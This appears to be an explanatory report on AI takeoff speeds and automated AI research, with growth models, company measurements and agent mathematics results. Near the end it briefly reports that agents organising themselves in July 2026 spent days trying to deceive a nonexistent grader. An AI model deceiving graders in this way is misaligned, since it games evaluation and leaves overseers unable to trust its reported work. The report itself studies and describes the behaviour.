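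Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a testable definition in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected a slow takeoff because someone would probably build a slightly less useful AI before anyone built an extremely useful one, and the earlier AI would already have changed the economy. The chimpanzee example did not persuade him, because evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies make their systems better at whatever is useful.

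Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. An AI company's models could improve enormously within months while world output hardly changed, so Christiano's slow takeoff and a rapid takeoff in AI capabilities could both happen. "Slow" is also a slightly misleading name, because a four-year doubling of world output would be by far the fastest growth in history.

Today's agents look more like what Hanson and Christiano expected. They help build the next model by writing code and running experiments alongside many human researchers, rather than rewriting their own minds. But thousands of copies inside one company can share discoveries that its competitors never see, which would bring back some of the concentration that Yudkowsky had in mind.

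### Why agents might speed up AI research

AI companies are short of researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at the leading companies grew by a factor of two to three each year between 2023 and 2025. An agent that could do a researcher's job would remove the need to hire at that rate, because a company could run as many copies as its computers could support.

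Long training matters here because research projects are long. An agent that loses track after an hour can write the code for an experiment, but someone else has to decide what the result means and what to try next. METR's estimated time horizons have grown from minutes to many hours, though mostly on software tasks with clear answers.

Copying an AI model is also much cheaper than educating another human researcher, which takes over twenty years. The company pays to train the model once and can then put thousands of copies to work the same day.

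One copy's discovery can then reach the others quickly. The copy can leave a note that thousands of agents read minutes later, and the company can train the discovery into the next model. But agents don't always learn from each other this way. Those in AI Village rarely used what others had written, while the OpenAI agents of July 2026 did so constantly.

Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng left the company she co-founded to lead work at OpenAI on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves its successors. The start-up Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars for the same purpose. This shows what investors and people in the industry expect, but it is weak evidence that they are right.

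### Why the takeoff might still be slow

Scaffolds make one kind of sudden jump less likely: the jump that could occur if people first ran a language model in a loop when the model was already very strong. People began doing this in 2023 with models that mostly failed, and each new model has since gone straight into software that brings out much of what it can do. This is what thezvi hoped for when he wanted people to build weak agents early.

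This argument has limits. OpenAI tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings, so some ability can still go unused for a while. Good scaffolds also let a new model contribute to research from its first day. Although they reduce the amount of unused ability, they don't slow a feedback loop once it has started.

Training takes time as well. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses "generation time" to mean the time needed to go once round the feedback loop. He shows that progress can approach infinity by a definite date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Otherwise, progress can still be faster than exponential. Suppose each generation takes six months, and the first doubles the quality of the software, the second multiplies it by four, the third by eight, and so on. After three years, quality would be about two million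 times higher, but after the first six months it would only have doubled, which is too small a gain to count as a takeoff.

Long autonomous training makes this worse. Avalon-M1's training took 200 updates, and by the end a single attempt could last just over five hours. If every attempt took a week and each update had to wait for the one before, 200 updates would take almost four years. Companies can overlap attempts and teach long tasks partly through shorter ones, so the real delay would be smaller. But extra computers can't do much to shorten a single attempt in which every step depends on the previous one.

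However, a generation doesn't always need a complete training run. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes an effort that took about four days. Partway through, a further-trained version of the agents' model became available, and the company switched the agents to it. So some improvements can complete the loop in days, though it is less clear whether large ones can.

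Agents also compete with their own experiments for computing power. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments. If a company has a million agents with ideas but only enough chips to test a thousand ideas, another million agents won't help much, except by improving the choice of which ideas to test.

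Finally, groups pay for coordination. Avalon-M1's teams spent 30% of their working time on it with only eight hires.

### A simple model with compute fixed

A small piece of mathematics helps to show how these arguments fit together. Let S be the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful AI work a company gets from the same computers, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then

growth rate of S = a × L^λ × S^(−β).

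The constant a sets the overall speed. The exponent λ measures the return to extra labour. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the growth rate. If λ is smaller, the growth rate less than doubles because some of the extra labour is wasted. The exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder. If β is 0.5, software that is four times as good improves half as fast with the same labour, because researchers have already found the easy improvements.

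If people do all the research, L grows only as fast as the company can hire. If agents do it, better software lets the same computers run more agents, or better ones, so L rises in proportion to S even though nobody has bought a single chip. The growth rate then becomes proportional to

S^(λ − β).

So growth accelerates when λ is greater than β, slows down when λ is smaller, and stays constant when the two are equal.

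Suppose software quality takes a year to double at first, and β is 0.5:

| λ | Time for the second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 12.8 months | 13.5 years |
| 0.50 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.66 | 10.7 months | 6.4 years |
| 1.00 | 8.5 months | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good. In the last row, the final five of them take only six months, so the process looks slow for a couple of years and then fits the definition of a rapid takeoff. With λ at 0.66, growth also accelerates, but the final five doublings take over two years. Acceleration alone isn't enough for a rapid takeoff. (The formula also predicts infinite quality at a finite date in the last two rows, so it must break down somewhere.)

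The values 0.41 and 0.66 are the exponents for code output in Avalon-M1's groups (β there, corresponding to λ here). Ten times as many agents produce 2.6 times the output if λ is 0.41, and 4.6 times if it is 0.66. These figures are only illustrative, because lines of code from groups of up to eight hires are a poor guide to the research output of a thousand agents.

λ can be low for reasons other than bad teamwork. Agents may have the same idea at the same time, especially if they are copies of each other. They may have to wait for each other's results. They may also lack enough compute for experiments. The formula leaves out this last limit, which makes acceleration look easier than it is.

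### How much AI research do agents already do?

AI companies' own measures mostly show a steep rise, but each is hard to interpret.

Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this figure. The figure would also rise if Anthropic gave Claude many small jobs and left people the few that determine how fast the next model improves.

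Cunningham and colleagues collect several other figures. Between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold, though this doesn't mean that progress rose eightfold. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Anthropic's researchers also estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is probably too high, and a METR survey of technical workers found estimates of 1.4 to 2 times. People may be poor judges of this, since an influential 2025 trial found that AI tools had made programmers less productive, contrary to their own estimates.

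OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute that agents use for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months, so the share must have started at 1% or less. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) adds that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

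These companies benefit, at least with investors, from appearing close to automated research, and outsiders can't check most of their figures. The figures also measure activity more than progress.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the missing part. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, more credit for experiments, and internet access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Their own findings weren't public, so the agent could not have looked them up or learned them in training.

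Both authors clearly rejected the results, giving overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those the authors had taken, but then dismissed their own ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their credit for running the model unspent.

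The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents added caveats and carried on. Agents in 2023 often failed because they didn't notice that something had gone wrong, but these agents didn't start again even when they had a written list of the problems.

That looks like a lack of agency more than a lack of knowledge, so in principle longer training could help. But reinforcement learning would need a reward for good research judgment, and here the reward came from experts who had spent months on the same question. A training run with tens of thousands of attempts can't use such graders. It might instead use later results, such as whether an idea still works at a larger scale, but that would make every attempt slower and more expensive.

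The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures, so the first scaffold probably did not cause them. Companies have since released stronger models, and a similar test of those could turn out differently. The result is fairly good evidence that agents in the summer of 2026 could not replace AI researchers, but much weaker evidence about agents in 2027.

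### What did 10,000 agents do in mathematics?

OpenAI's mathematics results are the best evidence that large groups of agents can do original research. On 8 September 2026, the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for about 90 years. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem was whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. According to the agents' proof, it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

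The work went roughly like this:

1. OpenAI gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof that flows stay smooth and others for a proof that they can break down. Agents could send messages only within their own group.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about a fluid without viscosity, in approximately 50 hours.
3. OpenAI's researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents over from other problems and gave them the first solution.
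4. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts for the others.
5. A group of around 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours turning it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

People made some of the most important decisions, including when to concentrate on one problem and how to pass ideas between groups, so the work was much less autonomous than one might assume from the number of agents. The agents seem to have spent most of their effort thinking rather than sending messages. They produced about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message.

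It is unclear how much the size of the group contributed. OpenAI says the model was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and the company didn't try the problem with a single agent. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had published ten results on problems with no major progress for at least a decade, and claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each. That suggests a strong model can do a lot without thousands of other agents. But, as the blogger Simon Willison (2026) points out, OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

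The agents also built on a recent human breakthrough. According to Quanta Magazine, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to make a fluid's motion break down by combining infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow. The outside force in their method did not stay smooth, and the agents appear to have fixed this one remaining defect.

The theorem is probably correct, because Lean has accepted a proof of it. But Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the Lean proof with the 165-page written one and found that they don't match. For example, one estimate in the written proof needs control over four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding step in Lean uses a different argument and so needs five. They claim only that the Lean version doesn't verify the written proof, not that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan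 Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs.

Official recognition will take longer. To award its million-dollar prize for the solution, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?*. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

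On 26 October, OpenAI announced that a model had solved half of another Clay Institute problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five outside physicists declared itself satisfied on 10 November. The committee checked that the Lean version, about a million lines of code, proved the right statement. Its members said they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not yet released.

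This proof extends a programme that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten thinks people would have finished it by the 1990s "if there had been ten Balabans". On this view, the programme was short of labour, which copied agents supplied. But Witten sees no similar starting point for the other half of the problem, which he guesses is still far from a solution. More copies therefore seem most useful on problems where someone has already found a promising approach.

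It is uncertain how much of this carries over to AI research. Agents can use Lean to check a mathematical proof without running a large experiment. A new training method is harder to test, because it may look good in a small experiment and fail in a large one. On the other hand, a company can use a better training method without understanding why it works, so it wouldn't have to wait for people to work through a long explanation first. Skipping that step would remove one source of delay in a takeoff and would also remove a useful safeguard.

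### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues try to answer this with numbers. They use a growth model of the same form as the one above, but don't assume that research labour rises in proportion to software quality. Their loop has three links, and it sustains its own acceleration if the product of their strengths is greater than 1:

- How much does more research effort improve the software? This is the ratio λ/β. When progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1.
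- How much does better software improve the models? They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling the efficiency of training adds about 4.5 points.
- How much do better models add to research effort? This is the link that nobody has measured well.

For the third link to be strong enough, given the first two, each point on the index must raise research effort by at least 15%. To estimate the actual increase, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If AI did not help Anthropic's engineers at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end, each point raised research effort by about 9%. At that rate, doubling the software's efficiency would raise research effort by a little under 50%, rather than the 100% the loop requires.

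They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger. They also stress that the calculation is rough, and two small changes show why.

First, the 9% gain per point is an average. If the first eight of those 16 points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each recent point would have been worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. Second, the threshold depends on how fast software improves. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year, but one of the estimates they list is tenfold. At that rate, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% average.

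Other changes move the result in the opposite direction. The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, and it applies to people's work, which is only one input to research. A gain of 1.4 to 2 times over the same 16 points would be only 2–4% per point. Research effort may also be growing much faster than it used to, now that agents do some of it, which would mean that each unit of effort achieves less. It therefore seems more likely that the loop has not yet passed the threshold, but the data can't rule out that it has.

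We can't judge from the speed of progress whether such agents would make a rapid takeoff more likely. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats AI self-improvement somewhat like an epidemic, with a reproduction number that is above 1 when each improvement leads to more than enough further improvement to offset the rising difficulty. AI could pass that point before anyone saw progress accelerate. Progress could also be very fast without AI passing it, for instance because companies kept buying more chips.

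A shortage of computing power could prevent a rapid takeoff. Some evidence suggests that better algorithms have helped mainly at large scale. In an extreme version that Cunningham and colleagues consider, algorithms stop helping once they have outgrown the computing power available for training. A population of agents with a fixed number of chips would then soon stop improving through better algorithms, however capable the agents were. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit huge training runs because those were the runs they expected to do. Agents with fixed compute would have good reason to look for algorithms that work well at smaller scale.

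Acceleration might also be narrow. Suppose two processes each use half of a company's training compute, and agents learn to make one of them ten times as efficient. Training as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as efficient, and it could never become more than twice as efficient even if that process needed no compute at all. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of burst a growth spurt. They expect agents to be most useful where results are easy to check, so models might improve quickly at programming and mathematics but slowly at work that is harder to grade.

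Compute doesn't have to stay fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which higher output funds further research and progress in one field helps others. In one simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of research elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years. Ord's point about generation time applies here too, because if chip factories and training runs keep taking months or years, growth can become very fast but can't reach the vertical part of the growth curve. Political opposition could also slow the supply of compute. In the United States, at least 20 data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance.

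Forecasters disagree about how soon AI could automate AI research. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that he has reluctantly come to believe that AI research will be automated from end to end. He gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor without help. A September 2026 paper by 22 researchers is more tentative. It says some extrapolations point to AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (September 2026).

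The sceptical forecasts come from an older METR study, dated August 2025. Experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective compute, which combines hardware and software progress, would triple in speed by 2029. People with strong forecasting records gave a median of 8%. These forecasts don't directly contradict Clark's, because a system could build its successor without people and still take as long as people did. But most of the evidence for automated research has appeared since that study, and the same forecasters might give higher probabilities now.

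### Does a takeoff need agency or a society?

In the growth model, agency and societies affect different terms. Agency determines whether another copy counts as research labour. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested would count as labour for engineering but add very little to judging whether an idea is good. If engineering takes three quarters of a project's time and agents made it instantaneous, projects would go only four times as fast, because people would still have to do the remaining quarter. More such agents wouldn't raise this limit, however well they worked together. Removing it would require agents that could also do the remaining quarter.

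Good organisation raises λ, which makes a big difference when there are many agents. If the exponents from Avalon-M1 held for much larger groups, a thousand times as many agents would produce 17 times the output with λ at 0.41 and 95 times with λ at 0.66. If β lay between these two values, organisation alone would determine whether progress sped up or slowed down.

But good organisation doesn't require a society that nobody designed. OpenAI's researchers themselves moved ideas between groups of agents, with help from software. In Avalon-M1's tests, agents working separately did almost as well as the full organisation but took longer. A company in a hurry would probably design whatever structure worked best rather than wait for one to emerge. A lasting society's accumulated knowledge could also help, but a company can already collect what its agents learn and train the next model on it.

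A spontaneous society could even slow a takeoff. The agents that joined together in July 2026 were good at organising themselves, but they spent days trying to deceive a grader that didn't exist, which is work that does nothing to improve software quality.

A company should be able to measure λ directly. It could give the same open research problem to groups of ten, a hundred and a thousand agents, with the same compute for experiments, and see how much faster the larger groups got a result that held up. It could then run the thousand agents again without letting them communicate. The first comparison would show how much extra copies speed up research, and the second how much of that speedup depends on communication.
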